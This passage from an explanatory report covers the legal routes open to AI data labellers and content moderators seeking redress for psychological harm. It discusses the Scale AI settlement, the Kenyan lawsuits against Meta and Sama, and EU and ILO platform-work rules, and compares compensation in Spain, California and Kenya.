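Workers have already used this test in wage claims against Scale AI. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* reports that a San Francisco court has preliminarily approved a $12.5 million settlement. It covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Scale AI disputed the claims, and the settlement does not establish that the company misclassified its workers or that anyone suffered psychological harm. The US Labor Department dropped its investigation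 of Scale AI in May 2025, according to Gazetteer SF.

Many workers can't get a public trial because they have agreed to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker settles the dispute. In 2023, a federal judge sent one moderator's claims to arbitration in a 2022 case against TikTok and its parent company over psychological harm, according to Shaak in *Class Action*. Arbitration is usually confidential and deals with one person at a time, so if a worker wins, colleagues with the same illness may never hear about it.

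### The Kenyan cases against Meta and Sama

Kenyan courts have gone further than most in letting outsourced workers sue their employer's client. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. In 2023, after the moderation centre closed, 183 moderators brought a second case over their dismissal. The moderators accuse the companies of forced labour, human trafficking, discrimination and harm to their mental health. Meta and the contractors deny this and say professionals at the workplace looked after the moderators' mental health (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

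Meta argued that it could not be sued in Kenya because it was incorporated elsewhere and did not employ the moderators. Toussaint Nothias, a researcher at New York University, describes how judges rejected both arguments. In Motaung's case, the judge accepted that Meta offers its products in Kenya and earns advertising revenue there. In the larger case, another judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used Facebook's software. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal upheld the decisions that Meta could face trial, MyJoyOnline reported.

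These rulings remove a barrier that outsourcing usually creates, but they don't establish that Meta harmed anyone. In June 2023 a judge also ordered Meta to provide psychiatric and psychological care while the case continued. Mediation failed that autumn, and in December the court refused the moderators' request to hold Meta in contempt.

Progress since then has been slow. The court postponed rulings in both cases in February 2026, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). In April it ordered a Meta director and several people who had given written evidence for Sama and the safety authorities to appear for cross-examination. By then the court had joined the two cases, which involved 187 former moderators, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). More than four years after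 Motaung sued, there appears to be no judgment on whether the companies are liable. Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a human rights group, The Oversight Lab, called for compensation for affected workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

In December 2024 the moderators' lawyers filed medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. CNN's *Facebook inflicted ‘lifelong trauma’ on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (2024) reports that he had diagnosed more than 140 moderators with PTSD and other conditions. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) adds that 81% of those examined had severe or extremely severe PTSD, and that Kanyanya considered the work its main cause. News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health* reports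 that the examinations took place about a year after the moderators had stopped doing the work.

These diagnoses can't show how common PTSD is among moderators, because people who are ill have more reason to join a lawsuit about mental harm.

A minimum rate of severe PTSD is hard to calculate because it should include everyone who ever worked at the centre, which could be many more people than the roughly 260 moderators Sama laid off in 2023. If all 113 people diagnosed with severe PTSD (81% of 140) were among those 260, and nobody else in the group had it, the group's rate would be 43%. But some of the 113 may have left before the layoffs. The reports also come from one side, and the court has not yet decided how much weight to give them. An expert for the companies might dispute the diagnoses or blame other causes, such as losing a job and a work permit at the same time.

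A newer case concerns AI training. Muthoni reports that 30 former Sama workers have sued Meta and Sama over work that included labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses. One of them alleges that his tasks were sexual from the first day, that this was not in his job description, and that some of the material showed children. He says that when he protested, the company gave him a secrecy agreement to sign. An exit form also barred workers from discussing the job for five years.

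The group wants the court to declare the secrecy agreement void, which could make it easier for other workers to give evidence. It is also asking for 3.6 billion shillings, or 100 million each, although 100 million each for 30 people would be three billion. The group's claims are still allegations.

In Kenya, *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (Mzalendo, 2024) would make an outsourcing company responsible for any claim arising from an employee's contract. The company could no longer defend itself by arguing that someone else benefited from the work. The Bill would also extend safety law to remote workers at such companies.

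Tech workers have challenged the Bill in the High Court. *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms' immunity law* (Wanjiku, 2025) reports that opponents believe it would give Meta and Google immunity. The original text does not explicitly give clients immunity, and it would help someone sue a contractor. But Meta could use it to argue that parliament meant only the contractor to be responsible, which would undermine the "true employer" argument. In July 2026 the majority leader of the National Assembly presented the Bill as a way to recognise remote workers, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported. The Bill does not appear to have become law.

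### New rules for platform work

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive is meant to curb false self-employment. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law, so courts have had little chance to apply it to raters or labellers.

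Leila Chaibi, a member of the European Parliament who helped pass the directive, told Rojas that it doesn't mention click workers. But its definition of platform work covers tasks done entirely online, so they aren't excluded. A rater on a platform that assigns tasks, times them and suspends people automatically would have a reasonable argument for employee status, and a stronger one than a specialist who chooses when to work and sets their own price.

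Platforms must also assess the psychosocial risks of their automated systems, which could include a timer that leaves workers no time to recover after an upsetting conversation. The duty covers the systems but not the content, and it applies only to platform workers who count as employees. The 1989 directive, which does cover disturbing material, would also protect these employees. Self-employed raters in the EU would have neither protection, and the directive doesn't protect people who do the work from Kenya or the Philippines.

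Another EU law requires large companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains, which could help workers abroad. The EU has since delayed the law and restricted it to the largest companies.

On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization's annual conference adopted a broader standard, Convention 193 on platform work, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) notes that the convention covers online tasks, including data labelling and content moderation. Everyone it covers, whether employee or contractor, should have a safe and healthy working environment.

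The ILO convention could close the largest gap in safety law, but workers can't yet rely on it in court because ILO conventions bind only the countries that ratify them. Governments still have to ratify and enforce it, and how its protections apply will depend on employment status, according to a news report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global* (2026). A moderator with an ordinary job in a contractor's office may also fall outside a treaty about platforms, though national employment law should already cover them.

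### The same injury in three countries

Suppose three people spend a year labelling the same violent videos for the same AI company. None has a history of mental illness, but each develops PTSD and can't work for 180 days. One is an employee of a contractor in Spain, one is a freelancer on a platform in California, and one is an employee of a contractor in Kenya.

The Spanish employee can ask for the illness to count as a work accident, with medical evidence that the job was its only cause. If the wage used to calculate sick pay is €50 a day, the employee would receive 75% of that for a work accident, or about €6,750 over the 180 days. For an ordinary illness, the employee would receive nothing for the first three days, 60% for the next 17 and 75% after that, a total of €6,510.

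The classification therefore makes little difference to basic sick pay, but it allows other claims. If the contractor broke safety rules, it must add 30% to 50% to the sick pay, which is €2,025 to €3,375 in this case. The employee can also sue the contractor for damages, and the contractor must then prove it took the necessary precautions. Holding the AI company liable would be harder, because Spanish law requires a client to supervise a contractor's safety measures mainly when the work is done on the client's premises.

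The Californian freelancer starts with no compensation insurance and no protection from federal safety law. They could claim compensation by arguing that they were really an employee, but they would have to prove that the work outweighed all other causes of their illness. Or they could sue the platform for negligence and try to show that warnings, breaks or a real right to refuse would have prevented the illness. If they accepted an arbitration clause when they joined, they might have to pursue that claim in private. If they lived in Florida, even proving that they were an employee would probably not bring them compensation, because they had no physical injury.

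A Kenyan employee can claim compensation under the Work Injury Benefits Act by showing that the illness arose from the job. The claim is against the contractor, which may have far less money than its client. Odongo reports that Sama made more than 1,000 employees redundant in April 2026. To get damages from the AI company, the worker would have to persuade a court that the company had acted as an employer or was responsible in some other way. The moderators suing Meta have won the right to argue this but are still waiting for a ruling on it.
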